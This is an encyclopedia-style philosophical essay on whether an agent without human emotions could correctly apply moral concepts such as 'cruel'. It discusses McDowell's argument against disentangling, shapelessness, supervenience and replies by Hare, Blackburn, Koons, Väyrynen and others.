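# Whether grasping moral concepts requires human emotions

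## The question and the distinctions it needs

Whether grasping moral concepts requires human emotions is a question in both moral philosophy and the philosophy of language. People learn words such as "cruel", "generous" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new situations. Some philosophers hold that human feelings and concerns guide this step, so a being without them would misapply the words. Others hold that such a being could use the words as well as anyone, though it might not care about what they describe.

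A purely cognitive agent can perceive, learn and reason, but it has no emotions and nothing matters to it. Suppose such an agent has learned "cruel" from being shown a boy kicking a dog, a guard starving a prisoner and a class taunting a new pupil. It then meets a different case. An old man has not heard from his daughter in ten years, and a neighbour begins to write him affectionate letters in the daughter's name because the neighbour enjoys watching him wait for the post. Nobody hits or insults him, and he is happier than he has been for years. Most people would still call what the neighbour does cruel. What must the agent have to reach that verdict, and to hesitate if a friend wrote the same letters out of pity?

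According to AAPAE's *Julius Kovesi on concepts and moral philosophy*, a page from Australia's association for professional and applied ethics, the philosopher Julius Kovesi thought that nobody can grasp the meaning of a term from a list of its instances, even a list without errors. There are innumerable ways to commit a murder, for example, and people will find new ones. But Kovesi thought the instances of "table" and "plant" were also open-ended, so open-endedness alone does not show that understanding moral words requires emotion. Learners need something beyond the list to recognize new cases, and the dispute is over whether, with moral words, emotion is part of it.

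### The terms of the dispute

A concept is what a speaker grasps when they understand a word, which is roughly how Roberts (2011) uses the term in *Shapelessness and the Thick*. A German speaker who understands "grausam" presumably grasps much the same concept as an English speaker who understands "cruel". A concept's extension is everything, actual and possible, to which it correctly applies. The neighbour's letters fall within the extension of "cruel" even if she is never found out and nobody ever calls them cruel. Following a concept means applying it correctly to new cases, whether or not one cares about what it picks out.

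Moral concepts are broadly either thin or thick. Thin concepts, such as good, bad, right and wrong, mainly evaluate. Thick concepts, such as cruel, selfish and tactful, evaluate and also describe something specific. Someone who learns only that an act was bad knows very little about what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* notes that a bad act is selfish only if the agent also put herself ahead of others to some degree. Facts can therefore overturn a thick judgement. *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge and Reflection* gives the example of infidelity, a charge that fails if the accused person did not break any agreement. Much of the debate about emotion uses thick concepts because they seem to tie evaluation and fact together most closely, but the question arises for thin ones too.

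Moral features also depend in some way on other features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the case of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems impossible for a second act to be right if it matches the first in every non-moral respect, including the sum, the method, the customers' trust in the manager and all the consequences. Philosophers say that the moral supervenes on the non-moral, meaning that two things cannot differ morally without also differing non-morally. So if the neighbour acts cruelly and the pitying friend does not, the two must also differ in some non-moral respect, as they do in their motives.

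Supervenience can be weak or strong. Under weak supervenience, two acts in the same possible world that match in their non-moral features must also match morally, but the link between the features could be different in another world. Under strong supervenience, the link is the same in all possible worlds. An agent needs the strong form to carry a verdict over to imagined cases, because an extension includes possible acts as well as actual ones. But even strong supervenience is only a claim that the two sets of features vary together, and it doesn't explain why. The agent can infer that some non-moral difference separates the neighbour from the friend, but it still has to find out which of their many differences matters.

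The features contrasted with evaluative ones are hard to name. "Natural" is ambiguous, and "descriptive" implies that evaluating a thing is not also describing it, when it might be. Roberts therefore calls them "non-evaluative". That is the safest choice here too, because it is disputed whether moral judgements describe anything.

Non-cognitivists think that moral judgements mainly express attitudes and do not state facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* gives the example of a man who dislikes a play. He can say that he dislikes it, which is a statement about himself and may be true or false, or he can boo. Some non-cognitivists think that calling an act wrong is much like booing it. Thick words such as "brave" need a fuller explanation because they also carry information. The usual proposal is that someone who calls a person brave attributes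 something like fearlessness to them and also expresses approval. *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* finds a general version of this proposal in Charles Stevenson and Richard Hare, two non-cognitivists of the mid-twentieth century. In this version, to call something X is to attribute certain purely descriptive qualities to it and to approve or disapprove of it because of them.

If thick words work that way, it seems that a purely cognitive agent could easily learn to apply "cruel" to the right things by learning the descriptive qualities and leaving out the disapproval. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* attributes to non-cognitivists the claim that people can master thick concepts independently of evaluation. Not every two-part account has this consequence, because an account can let the evaluation help determine what the word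 applies to. If the claim is right, the descriptive part of "cruel" must cover the case of the letters, even though the man is happier than before, and exclude the dentist.

In a related doctrine about the mind in general, David Hume and his followers separate belief from passion. A belief represents how things are, a passion or desire moves someone to act, and neither contains the other. *Moral Motivation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of believing that an antibiotic will cure a certain infection. A person can believe this without being at all moved to take the medicine. She is moved only if she also wants to be well, or judges that she ought to treat the infection. Humeans extend the point to moral beliefs, but some philosophers, including John McDowell, reject that extension.

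The Humean separation and non-cognitivism are often held together, but they are different views with different consequences for the agent with no emotions. A Humean who thinks that moral judgements are beliefs can allow that the agent sincerely judges the letters cruel and is unmoved. A non-cognitivist has to say that the agent makes no real moral judgement, because it lacks the attitude that such a judgement expresses, although it might predict everyone else's judgements perfectly. The missing attitude is not always an emotion. Hare thought of moral judgements as a kind of universal prescription, and the philosopher Allan Gibbard has analysed them as the acceptance of norms or plans, so on their accounts an agent that planned but felt nothing might still make moral judgements.

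### Four things an agent might need

"You need emotions to understand morality" can mean at least four things.

1. The agent must have some emotions. Some things must matter to it, though its feelings may be unlike any that people have.
2. The agent must have human emotions, such as pity, indignation and shame. It must share what the literature calls our affective nature, the emotions, concerns and felt responses typical of human beings.
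3. The agent must share the particular concern behind a concept. To follow a warrior community's word for "noble" it must itself admire what the warriors admire.
4. The agent must try to make sense of that concern. It must ask what the warriors see in the deeds they praise, whether or not it comes to admire them.

A person can have human emotions without sharing the concern behind a particular moral concept. A modern reader of an old saga has the ordinary human emotions, but she does not share the characters' concern, because she does not think that an insult at a feast calls for a killing. She notices that a man who lets the insult pass loses his allies and his standing, and that his sons will lose theirs too. After a few hundred pages, she can tell which deeds the characters will find shameful. Her success would show that someone can follow a concept without sharing the concern behind it,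 but not whether she could have done so without emotions, since she may have used her own throughout.

McDowell's 1981 essay *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following*, the usual starting point for the dispute, explicitly draws one of these distinctions. He imagines an outsider trying to predict how a close-knit community will use its word for a virtue. In a passage that Koons quotes in *Emotions and Incommensurable Moral Concepts* (2001), McDowell grants that the outsider need not share the community's admiration ("there need be no difficulty about that"). But he doubts that the outsider could predict the word's use "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration". On its face, this requires only that the outsider try to make sense of the admiration.

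Koons attributes a much stronger view to McDowell, that a creature must share our affective nature to follow our moral concepts. The stronger view might follow from the weaker one if making sense of human admiration required human emotions, but that further premise needs its own defence. Perhaps a being with quite different feelings could make sense of it by analogy with what matters to it, or a being with no feelings could do so by working out what people pursue, what they give up for it and what they say when they lose it. Whether they could depends largely on whether "making sense" of a concern is itself partly a matter of feeling.

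The distinction between having some emotions and having human ones also matters. Koons thinks that being a moral agent requires certain emotional responses, but he adds in a footnote that alien emotions could be enough. An argument that moral life requires some kind of feeling would therefore not show that it requires human emotions.

### Three things an agent might achieve

It is just as easy to be vague about the other half of the question, what the agent is supposed to be able to do. It might predict how competent people will apply a word, understand why the word applies, or make sincere judgements of its own and act on them as a moral agent does.

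An atheist lawyer might advise publishers in a country with a law against blasphemy. She thinks nothing is blasphemous, because there is no god to offend, so she never sincerely applies the word. But she can almost always predict which of the publishers' cartoons believers will call blasphemous. If she has read some theology, she may also understand why believers object to one drawing but not to another that looks cruder. If she has only noticed that complaints follow any picture of a certain figure, she may predict just as well for years and then fail on the first cartoon that offends believers without showing him.

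That failure is why prediction is an awkward test. Success on cases much like the old ones is weak evidence of understanding, since a learner can succeed by tracking a feature that merely happens to accompany the right one. Success on the neighbour's letters would be stronger evidence. An accurate prediction can also match a mistaken verdict. The extension of "cruel" contains all the acts that are cruel, and a whole community may overlook some of them, as people have done with the treatment of animals and prisoners. An agent that predicted such a community's verdicts perfectly would reproduce its blind spots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same distinction for "distributively just". Knowing what the term really applies to requires knowing which features in fact make a distribution good, while predicting the insiders' verdicts requires knowing only which features they think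 do so. McDowell frames his challenge in terms of prediction, and most of the evidence will be evidence of prediction too. Following a concept requires somewhat more, because the agent must get the case right even where its teachers would get it wrong.

Following a moral concept requires less than moral agency, however. Philosophers use "amoralist" for someone who correctly judges what is wrong but is not moved by it. They disagree about whether such a person judges in the full sense, and non-cognitivists have particular reason to doubt it. But the amoralist can still sort cruel acts from kind ones, which is what matters for following a concept. A finding that an emotionless agent would make a bad friend, or would not care whom it hurt, therefore does not settle whether it could follow moral concepts.

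### The two positions and what could test them

McDowell argues that nobody could apply a moral concept to new cases from wholly outside the concern that gives the concept its point. Koons replies that this argument shows only that a person must have a moral concept to apply it, and doesn't show which emotions are needed to have the concept.

If the claims are put this way, Koons and McDowell could both be right. Koons's reply is an objection to the claim that following a moral concept requires human emotions. In the words quoted, McDowell requires an attempt at understanding, which an emotionless agent might or might not be able to make. So it matters which of the four requirements a piece of evidence tests.

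Some of the evidence comes from argument. If everything cruel is similar in some way that we can describe in non-evaluative terms, an agent that thinks but does not feel could in principle learn that similarity and ignore the concern behind the concept. If there is no such similarity, we still need to ask why feeling, rather than more thinking, should supply what is missing.

The rest comes from actual learners. An anthropologist who masters a foreign moral vocabulary without adopting its values is evidence against the need to share a community's concern, but she has a full set of human emotions. People with reduced emotional responses are closer to the disputed case. If they classify new cases as others do, that weakens the claim that human emotions are necessary, though they still have some emotional responses and grew up among people with fuller ones. Language models, which learn from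 very large bodies of text, may have no emotions at all. That would make them the nearest thing to a purely cognitive agent that anyone can examine, but they learn from the words of people who do have emotions. If a model judged the case of the old man's letters correctly, that might show that emotion is unnecessary, or only that a learner can rely on judgments other people reached through their emotions.

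## McDowell's argument that moral concepts cannot be learned from outside

In a 1981 essay, reprinted in *Mind, Value, and Reality* (1998), McDowell attacks an account of valuing on which a person who calls an act cruel does two separate things. She detects some feature that the act has regardless of how anyone feels about it, and she takes up an attitude towards that feature. McDowell calls separating the two the "disentangling manoeuvre". He doubts that it always works, because if it did, someone who ignored the attitude completely could still learn where the word applies.

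Croom takes from Allan Gibbard an invented case in which a moral concept looks easy to learn from outside. A tribe called the Kumi have the word "gopa". When they see that someone has killed a member of another group in the face of danger, they conclude that the act is gopa, and then they glory in it. A visitor who felt revulsion at the killing, or felt nothing, could easily learn the word, because she would only need to check for a killing, a victim from another group and some danger. The glorying comes afterwards and does not help to decide which acts count as gopa. If every moral concept worked this way, a purely cognitive agent could follow all of them.

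### Why Hare and Mackie were the targets

Roberts explains that McDowell's targets were Hare and the Oxford philosopher J. L. Mackie. Hare was a non-cognitivist, while Mackie thought that moral judgements express beliefs, all of them false because the world contains no moral features. Despite this difference, McDowell thinks they share a picture of a value-free world onto which people project their values. He admits in a note that talk of projection does not strictly fit Hare, but thinks this makes no difference to the argument.

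Hare needed a value-free feature to explain how moral judgements can be consistent. He thought that anyone who judges a thing good because it has certain qualities is logically committed to judging other things with those qualities good. Speakers make sense to one another only if they keep applying a word to the same kind of thing, and Hare thought this was as true of "courageous" as of "red". So he thought "courageous" had to pick out a set of value-free qualities, and he made that set part of the word's meaning. Mackie also thought there had to be such a set but did not count it as part of the meaning.

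An argument about meanings alone would therefore not have answered Mackie. McDowell instead asks whether each moral concept has a matching value-free class, whatever the right theory of meaning is. He doesn't limit the question to thick concepts. Roberts points out that McDowell never distinguishes thick from thin concepts in the essay, and that the passages he cites from Mackie are about thin ones. Later philosophers, including Bernard Williams and Hilary Putnam, drew on McDowell to argue against splitting the meaning of thick words into two parts. Roberts thinks this is a different argument from the essay's.

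In *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985), McDowell agrees with Mackie on one point: in ordinary evaluative thought, we seem to be responding to aspects of the world. He says non-cognitivists deny this because they begin with an idea of what a fact can be that leaves no room for values, never because they have attended carefully to what valuing is like.

### The argument in steps

The 1981 argument can be set out in five steps.

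1. If disentangling is always possible, then for every evaluative concept there is a feature that competent users respond to when they apply it, and this feature is there independently of anyone's experience of value.
2. If there is such a feature, an outsider could in principle learn to recognize it. She could then predict how insiders will use the word in new cases, without even trying to make sense of what they admire or condemn.
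3. It is not plausible that an outsider could do this for every evaluative concept.
4. Supervenience does not make it more plausible. Moral differences can depend on non-moral ones even if the things that fall under a moral concept have nothing non-evaluative in common that sets them apart.
5. So we have no good reason to think that disentangling is always possible.

In *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument*, Olle Blomberg reconstructs a longer argument, with two further premises, that non-cognitivism is false. The first premise is that people apply at least some moral words as genuine concepts, which they can get right or wrong. The second is that, if non-cognitivism is true, they can do this only where the word picks out a genuine value-free feature. McDowell himself presses non-cognitivists on this point, saying that if they give up disentangling, they make it doubtful whether evaluative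 language expresses judgements at all, as opposed to "a kind of sounding off". But the shorter argument matters more for the agent without emotions, because it concerns who can follow a concept.

The word "always" limits what the argument could show. McDowell's opponents need disentangling to work for every evaluative concept, so a single failure would refute them. But an outsider might still be able to learn most moral words, perhaps including "gopa", even if "cruel" could not be learned from outside.

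An outsider might notice that insiders apply a word to whatever they visibly admire, and predict its use by predicting their admiration. Even if she did well, this would not show that disentangling works, because the feature she tracks must be independent of anyone's experience of value, and "what these people admire" is not. To predict their admiration in a new kind of case, she would also presumably have to work out what they admired in the old ones.

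It is less clear what else counts as a genuine feature. Blomberg complains that McDowell gives no examples, and takes him to mean the kinds of things natural science could describe. If that excluded intentions and hopes, the outsider would fail with "cruel" simply because she could not mention what the neighbour who forged the letters was trying to do, and McDowell's argument would succeed too easily. A fairer test would let her use every non-evaluative fact, including facts about what people feel, want, believe and promise.

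### Why supervenience does not help the outsider

A natural reply to McDowell's doubt is that the moral supervenes on the non-moral. Every moral difference comes with a non-moral difference, so it seems that a patient outsider could learn a moral word by tracking the non-moral facts.

A small example shows why this does not follow. Suppose that acts had only four non-moral features, each present or absent: the act causes pain, the agent enjoys it, the other person agreed to it, and the other person knows about it. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 kinds of act. Each kind can be labelled cruel or not cruel, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort them. Supervenience requires only that acts of the same kind get the same label. All 65,536 sortings satisfy this, including one on which an act is cruel only if it is painless and the other person agreed to it.

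Now suppose that the insiders label ten acts for the outsider, each of a different kind. Six kinds remain, so 2⁶ = 64 sortings fit everything she has seen. She then meets an eleventh act, of a new kind. It is cruel in exactly 32 of the 64 sortings, so supervenience and the ten correct examples give her no information about whether it is cruel. Even if she had seen fifteen of the sixteen kinds, two sortings would remain, one in which the last kind is cruel and one in which it is not.

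She would do much better if she knew that the word followed a simple rule. Suppose it applies to acts with a fixed combination of features, such as acts that cause pain, that the agent enjoys and that the other person did not agree to. Each of the four features must then be required, excluded or irrelevant, which leaves only 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible rules. The outsider could start with one cruel act and compare it with four others, each changing a different feature. By seeing which changes reversed the verdict, she would learn from five examples how the word applies to every combination of the features.

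Hare assumes that a rule of roughly this kind exists, though it may be much more complicated. Supervenience doesn't supply one. Simon Blackburn, a non-cognitivist who replied to McDowell in the same 1981 volume, thinks non-cognitivists can do without such a rule. In a passage that Blomberg quotes, Blackburn does not demand that all the things we have a certain attitude to form one kind. He says only that it worries us if we react differently to two things and cannot draw a distinction between them. Any of the 65,536 sortings would pass that test. Blackburn also accepts that an outsider might be unable to master some of our concepts, so a non-cognitivist can consistently grant McDowell's point about outsiders.

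The model is partly unfair to the outsider because it treats every sorting as equally likely. Real learners expect similar cases to get similar labels, and this usually serves them well. But an outsider who relies on that expectation with "cruel" is assuming that cases of cruelty resemble one another in ways she can recognize without evaluating anything. She may be right, but supervenience gives her no reason to think so.

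### Cruelty and shapelessness

The model is also simpler than real life because anyone could write out the sixteen kinds and mark the cruel ones. Real acts have no such complete list. McDowell says that however many of the things a moral word applies to we list and describe in non-moral terms, there may be no way to group just those things together using only non-moral terms. Philosophers call such a concept shapeless. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* defines this more precisely as the claim that the things an evaluative concept applies to are not unified by any real similarity that we could understand without using evaluative terms. This is supposed to hold whether or not anyone thought that such a similarity was part of the word's meaning.

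The philosopher Margaret Little illustrated the idea with examples of cruelty. Kicking a dog can be cruel, and so can teasing a sensitive person or forgetting an invitation. But a spinal tap, in which a doctor draws fluid from a patient's lower back with a needle, is not cruel, although it hurts.

An outsider looking for what cruel acts have in common might start with pain. But the spinal tap probably hurts more than the teasing, and a forgotten invitation does not hurt as a kick does. She might include every kind of distress and add that the agent must intend it, but that would exclude the person who forgot as well as the doctor. If she says instead that cruel acts cause distress without benefiting the person who suffers it, then a woman who breaks off her engagement to a man who still loves her is cruel, however gently she does it. Perhaps cruel acts are those that show too little regard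 for someone else's suffering. That seems to fit all of these cases, but "too little" means less than one ought to have, so the description is now evaluative. Philosophers disagree about whether a longer, non-evaluative definition could succeed.

Croom makes a similar argument about courage. He takes the description "strength and determination in the face of conflict" and imagines someone who wants to read in peace in a room full of crying babies and, with great determination, slaps every one of them. Nobody would call that courageous. Croom thinks it takes an evaluative outlook to see why not, and that adding a requirement such as "an appropriate amount" of good sense would only bring evaluation back into the definition. He is right about "appropriate", but the example is weak. The person slapping the babies is in no danger, and an outsider who had noticed the danger in earlier cases of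 courage would also refuse to call the slapping courageous. The example shows that one description fails, which is much easier than showing that they all do.

McDowell considers in a note whether our language might merely lack a neutral term for what the things under a moral concept share, so that we could coin one. He thinks that such a term might be learnable only by people who have already mastered the evaluative one. Suppose someone introduces "druel" for exactly the acts that are cruel, without any condemnation. If the only way to teach the word is to say that it applies wherever "cruel" does, a learner has to work out which acts are cruel before she can use it.

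### What McDowell asks of the outsider

McDowell's outsider does not share the community's admiration and makes no attempt to understand it. Blomberg compares her to an extremely disengaged anthropologist and stresses that McDowell does not claim that anyone is ever in her position. If non-cognitivism is true, a person in that position, real or imaginary, must be able to learn the community's moral words.

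The atheist lawyer who advises publishers on blasphemy may or may not be an outsider in McDowell's sense. She is one only if she has merely noticed which pictures bring complaints. If she understands why believers object to a drawing, McDowell can accept that she predicts their verdicts.

Hare's reply misses this distinction. In a 1997 book, he imagines being a hard-bitten person who recognizes the qualities that people call kind but does not esteem them. If he then met someone with very similar qualities, he says, he could easily predict that other people would call that person kind too. McDowell could agree, provided that the hard-bitten person had tried to see what others esteem in kindness. Blomberg also objects that Hare assumes the qualities people call kind are purely descriptive, which is what McDowell questions. The prediction also depends heavily on what counts as similar. A nurse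 who tells a patient an unwelcome truth resembles a visitor who insults him, since both upset him by what they say. She also resembles a friend who brings him soup, since both are trying to help. To know which similarity will matter, Hare's hard-bitten person needs some idea of why people value kindness.

### How Koons makes the claim stronger

Koons bases his stronger reading, that grasping moral concepts requires sharing our affective nature, largely on McDowell's passage about supervenience. On his reconstruction, cruel acts form no recognizable kind at the natural level, so a purely cognitive faculty has no natural feature to detect, and following the concept must depend partly on emotion. But McDowell doesn't mention emotion in that passage. He concludes that to understand why just these things belong together, one may have to understand the moral term.

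The rest of the essay gives Koons's reading some support, because McDowell is also attacking the Humean separation of belief from passion. Croom quotes him considering whether evaluation might be "in some way percipient", or might expand our sensitivity to how things are. Croom, who defends McDowell, also goes further than the passage about the outsider, saying that mastering moral concepts requires a moral upbringing and "moral eyes". But even if feelings help human beings to notice cruelty, there may be other ways to notice it. Croom also quotes McDowell as saying that our affective propensities allow us to come to care about the things that we learn to see as belonging together. That explains why people care about cruelty once they can recognize it, which is a different matter from how they learn to recognize it.

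The more modest reading also has a problem because, as Blomberg points out, it is unclear how grasping the point of an evaluation differs from accepting it. Grasping the point cannot mean finding a neutral description that picks out the same acts, because then the disentangling would have succeeded. It could mean feeling some of the admiration, if only in imagination, or it could just mean reasoning about what people want and why. An agent without emotions would be unable to do the first but could still do the second.

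### A prejudice removed

McDowell is also more cautious than the usual summaries of his argument suggest. In the passage about the outsider, he asks whether it is at all plausible that disentangling always succeeds, but he does not assert that it sometimes fails. In the passage about supervenience, he says there "may" be no way of grouping the items in non-evaluative terms, and that understanding why they belong together "may" require understanding the moral term.

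Väyrynen and Roberts both say that McDowell claims only to remove a prejudice against shapelessness, not to prove that moral concepts are shapeless. Roberts describes the prejudice as the belief that our evaluative practice can count as rational only if non-evaluative classifications correspond to our evaluative ones. McDowell spends much of the essay arguing against that belief, using Wittgenstein's remarks about following a rule.

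A doubt counts against Hare because he holds that a neutral pattern must exist in every case. Blomberg thinks the burden of proof is therefore on Hare, since McDowell needs only one exception. But the same doubt does not show that a purely cognitive agent would misapply "cruel". That would require showing both that cruelty is shapeless and that an agent without emotions could not make sense of why people condemn it. McDowell's essay establishes neither claim, and Väyrynen knows of no direct argument for the first in the literature. The strongest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone explicitly defend is that, for all we know, moral and other evaluative concepts are shapeless, which leaves open the possibility that they are not.

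## Whether moral concepts pick out a natural pattern

Philosophers sometimes express McDowell's doubt by saying that cruel acts are not a natural kind. The phrase can mislead, because philosophers of science use it differently. In their sense, gold is a natural kind. Every gold atom has 79 protons, which explains why samples of gold melt at the same temperature and do not rust, so a chemist who has tested a few samples knows how the others will behave. Things that weigh more than a kilogram are not a natural kind, because a chemist who knows only that about an object can predict almost nothing else about it. But anyone with scales can sort these things from lighter ones without valuing anything.

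In a passage that Roberts emphasizes, McDowell says that the things a moral term applies to need not form "a kind recognisable as such at the level supervened upon", meaning the non-evaluative level. Cruel acts would form such a kind if someone could tell them from other acts using only non-evaluative facts, even if no science had any use for the grouping. The method would also have to work for new cases. A complete list of the cruel acts in history would separate them from all other past acts, but no one could use it to tell whether an act tomorrow was cruel.

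### Two claims about the missing pattern

Väyrynen distinguishes two ways to deny that cruelty has a non-evaluative pattern. The first is to claim that no such pattern is part of the meaning of "cruel", so people can understand the word without knowing of one. The second is to claim that cruel acts share no non-evaluative similarity for inquiry to reveal. Alexander Miller had already drawn a closely related distinction between "intensional" and "extensional" readings of shapelessness, and both he and Gerald Lang accuse McDowell of conflating the two.

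People can understand a word without knowing what unites the things it refers to. They understood "water" for thousands of years before anyone knew about hydrogen and oxygen, yet the water they drank was H₂O all along. Cruel acts might similarly have something non-evaluative in common, even if speakers can't work out what it is from the meaning of "cruel".

The claim about meaning is enough to refute Hare, who made the value-free qualities part of what moral words mean, but it does much less damage to other opponents. Blackburn thinks we have to apply moral standards to tell which moral quality an act has, and that nobody can prove these standards correct by analysing concepts alone. In a sentence Väyrynen quotes, he says that "bad people moralize badly, but need not be confused". Reductive naturalists think a moral property is a property we can also pick out in non-evaluative terms. A crude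 hedonist, for instance, thinks being good is being pleasant. He can say that this is a discovery, like the discovery that water is H2O, and that "good" never meant "pleasant". An argument about meanings does not refute his view, so McDowell's supporters need the claim about the acts.

They also need it to show that a purely cognitive agent would go wrong. If only the claim about meaning is true, the agent could learn what "cruel" means, collect cases that its teachers agree on, and look for what they have in common, much as chemists did with water.

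The claim about the acts is hard to support. Väyrynen found no direct argument for it in the literature and rejects several quick arguments for it. A pattern too complicated for anyone to state or think about would still be a pattern. The claim does not follow from the common view that nobody can reasonably infer a moral conclusion from wholly non-moral premises. It doesn't even follow if goodness is something over and above every natural property. G. E. Moore held that view but allowed that all good things might share some natural property, in which case goodness would have a non-evaluative pattern. Väyrynen thinks McDowell's use of Wittgenstein on rule-following may show that we cannot discover a pattern merely by reflecting on our concepts, which again is a point about meaning.

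### The child and the chocolate

Arguments for shapelessness usually rely on examples in which new facts keep reversing the verdict. Kirchin (2010), in *The Shapelessness Hypothesis*, imagines a young child who badly wants chocolate. It might be cruel for an adult not to share it with her. But if the adult refuses because the chocolate may rot her teeth, the refusal can be kind. And if someone has just hurt her feelings, it may be kinder to comfort her by sharing the chocolate, despite the risk to her teeth. Kirchin suggests that such variations can go on indefinitely, and that our concept of kindness might therefore "outrun" any non-ethical description of kind acts.

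A learner who had seen only the first two versions might decide that protecting a child's teeth makes a refusal kind, and would then get the third one wrong. She could add an exception for hurt feelings, but she would soon need an exception to that exception, for a child who has learned to look hurt whenever she sees a sweet shop. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the abundance of such exceptions as the main motive for particularism, the view that an act's moral status depends on how its features combine in each situation and not on moral principles.

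Opponents of particularism use examples with the same structure. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith describe people who learn that an act breaks a promise and judge it wrong. When they learn that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, they judge the act right. When they learn that many more lives were lost as a result, they judge it wrong again. Jackson, Pettit and Smith use the example to illustrate how much our moral judgements depend on descriptive information. The changes of mind look orderly, since someone could reproduce them by counting the lives lost and giving a promise less weight than a life.

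The verdicts about the chocolate may also follow a pattern. In the second and third versions, the kind adult does what he thinks is best for the child overall, and her teeth and feelings matter because they affect what is best for her. A learner who saw this could also judge the case of the child outside the sweet shop. So the example shows that a short list of surface features won't capture kindness, but it doesn't show that nothing deeper unites the cases. A defender of shapelessness can fairly reply that "best for the child" is itself an evaluation, but then the case for the shapelessness of kindness depends on the shapelessness of welfare, which the example doesn't establish.

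Kirchin concludes that the traditional use of shapelessness as an argument against non-cognitivism is "left wanting". He offers only a partial defence of it and does not claim that his example settles the matter. A review of his later book, *Thick Evaluation*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that he also finds the argument inconclusive in that book.

### What the outsider's failure would show

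Roberts suggests that the lack of a non-evaluative pattern would readily explain why McDowell's outsider is expected to fail. But Roberts says this does not establish shapelessness, and that nobody has a decisive argument against it either.

She also describes a view, adapted from a proposal by the philosophers Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, on which a pattern exists but the outsider would almost certainly fail. On this view, to call an act tactful is to say that it is good because of features of a certain general sort, perhaps features that have to do with concern for other people's feelings. The word's meaning does not specify the features, but they form a fixed set, and any act that has them is good because of them. The outsider could in principle spot the set, but would find this very difficult unless she made the evaluation herself.

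Tactful acts vary enough to baffle an outsider. Staying in a conversation can be tactful, and so can slipping away from it. Even a rude interruption can be tactful if it stops the speaker from making a terrible blunder. But an outsider would be baffled whether the pattern was very complicated or did not exist, so we can't infer from her bafflement which is true. The premise that she would fail is also only a judgement about what seems plausible.

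If tactful acts share a non-evaluative pattern, even a very complicated one, an agent with no feelings might find it with a much better memory than any human outsider and many more examples to study. If they share no such pattern, no amount of memory would let the agent sort tactful acts by their non-evaluative features alone.

### Learning from a limited number of cases

Jackson, Pettit and Smith think that the way people learn moral words shows that there must be a pattern. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defends shapelessness against them and sets out their argument in detail. People meet a limited number of right and wrong acts while learning the words, but later apply the words correctly to new acts, so they cannot have memorized every case. Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that the acts a moral word applies to must have something in common that learners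 pick up, even if it is enormously complex.

Wittgenstein's remarks about games suggest a reply. He thought games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities. Chess and poker are contests, poker and patience use cards, and patience and bouncing a ball against a wall are solitary amusements. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that these games still share an either-or feature, because each is a contest, uses cards, or is a solitary amusement.

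Tsu points out that any four games trivially share the either-or feature of being one of those four. He accepts that Jackson, Pettit and Smith mean something less trivial, an either-or list of features that would also cover new games. But the list must also exclude things that resemble games, such as lawsuits, which are contests, and fortune-telling, which can use cards. Someone who has built the list from known games also needs a reason to expect the next game to have a feature already on it.

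Tsu repeats an objection from the philosopher Jay Garfield, who thinks that any common feature would have to be short and clear enough for people to learn, so it is odd that nobody has stated it. This objection is not very strong. Native speakers of English can tell at once that "the red big balloon" sounds wrong, although most of them could not state the rule about the order of adjectives. People may also follow a pattern in moral matters that they cannot put into words. Tsu is right, though, that Jackson, Pettit and Smith need to explain how people learn such a pattern.

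He also describes two theories on which people can use a concept without relying on a feature common to all its instances. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people identify robins as birds faster than they identify penguins as birds. On her theory, learners pick up the features of typical examples, which other examples may lack. John Horty, who studies the logic of reasoning with exceptions, explains competence with a concept in terms of default rules. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, and withdraws the inference on hearing that Tweety is a penguin.

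If either theory is right, Jackson, Pettit and Smith are wrong to insist on a feature that all the cases share. But neither theory suggests that learners need emotions. A purely cognitive agent could store typical cases of cruelty and compare new acts with them. It could also learn the default rule that hurting someone for fun is cruel. If it could classify acts correctly by measuring their resemblance in non-evaluative terms, it would have found a non-evaluative pattern, although a looser one than Hare had in mind.

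The result would depend on how the agent measures similarity. The neighbour's letters to the old man resemble the pitying friend's letters in nearly every respect and hardly resemble kicking a dog. An agent that gave every feature equal weight would therefore group the two sets of letters together and put the kick elsewhere. It would need to learn that the writer's motive matters far more than the paper, the postmark or the old man's smile. Rosch's and Horty's theories allow for an agent to learn this from examples, but they don't guarantee that it will.

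Tsu raises the same difficulty about a second argument by Jackson, Pettit and Smith. They think it a platitude that words apply to things because of how those things are. That is why critics ask defenders of abortion to explain why they oppose infanticide, and ask people who object to contraception as unnatural why they don't object to spectacles. If right acts shared no pattern at the non-evaluative level, Jackson, Pettit and Smith say, it would be incredible that people apply "right" so consistently to them and to nothing else. Tsu replies that the platitude is empty until they say which similarities count. He adds that people consistently use "jade" for two quite different minerals, jadeite and nephrite.

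Jade is a poor comparison because someone learning the word has only two minerals to remember, whereas people keep finding new ways to be cruel. But the argument has another weakness, because each of those challenges can be met with just a relevant difference between two cases, and such differences can exist without any overall pattern, as with supervenience.

### A pattern in the acts or in the learners

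Particularists can also grant that learners recognize something common to all the cases, and say that it is evaluative. As Roberts explains McDowell's view, what cruel acts have in common is that they are cruel, and a person who lacks the concept cannot pick this out. This reply is consistent, but by itself it explains very little. Jackson, Pettit and Smith ask how a child who has learned from the kicked dog and the starved prisoner can tell that the forged letters are cruel too. Answering that she recognizes the cruelty in all three does not explain how she does so.

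McDowell's fuller answer, which he borrows from the philosopher Stanley Cavell, is that learners apply words to new cases in the same way because they share "routes of interest and feeling", among much else. Tsu's example is the Chinese concept of filial piety. A foreigner sees a man who is no longer young put on a colourful costume and dance for his aged parents. The foreigner might watch several such performances and notice what they have in common, but still have no idea why people call them acts of piety, because he doesn't share the way of life that gives the dance its point.

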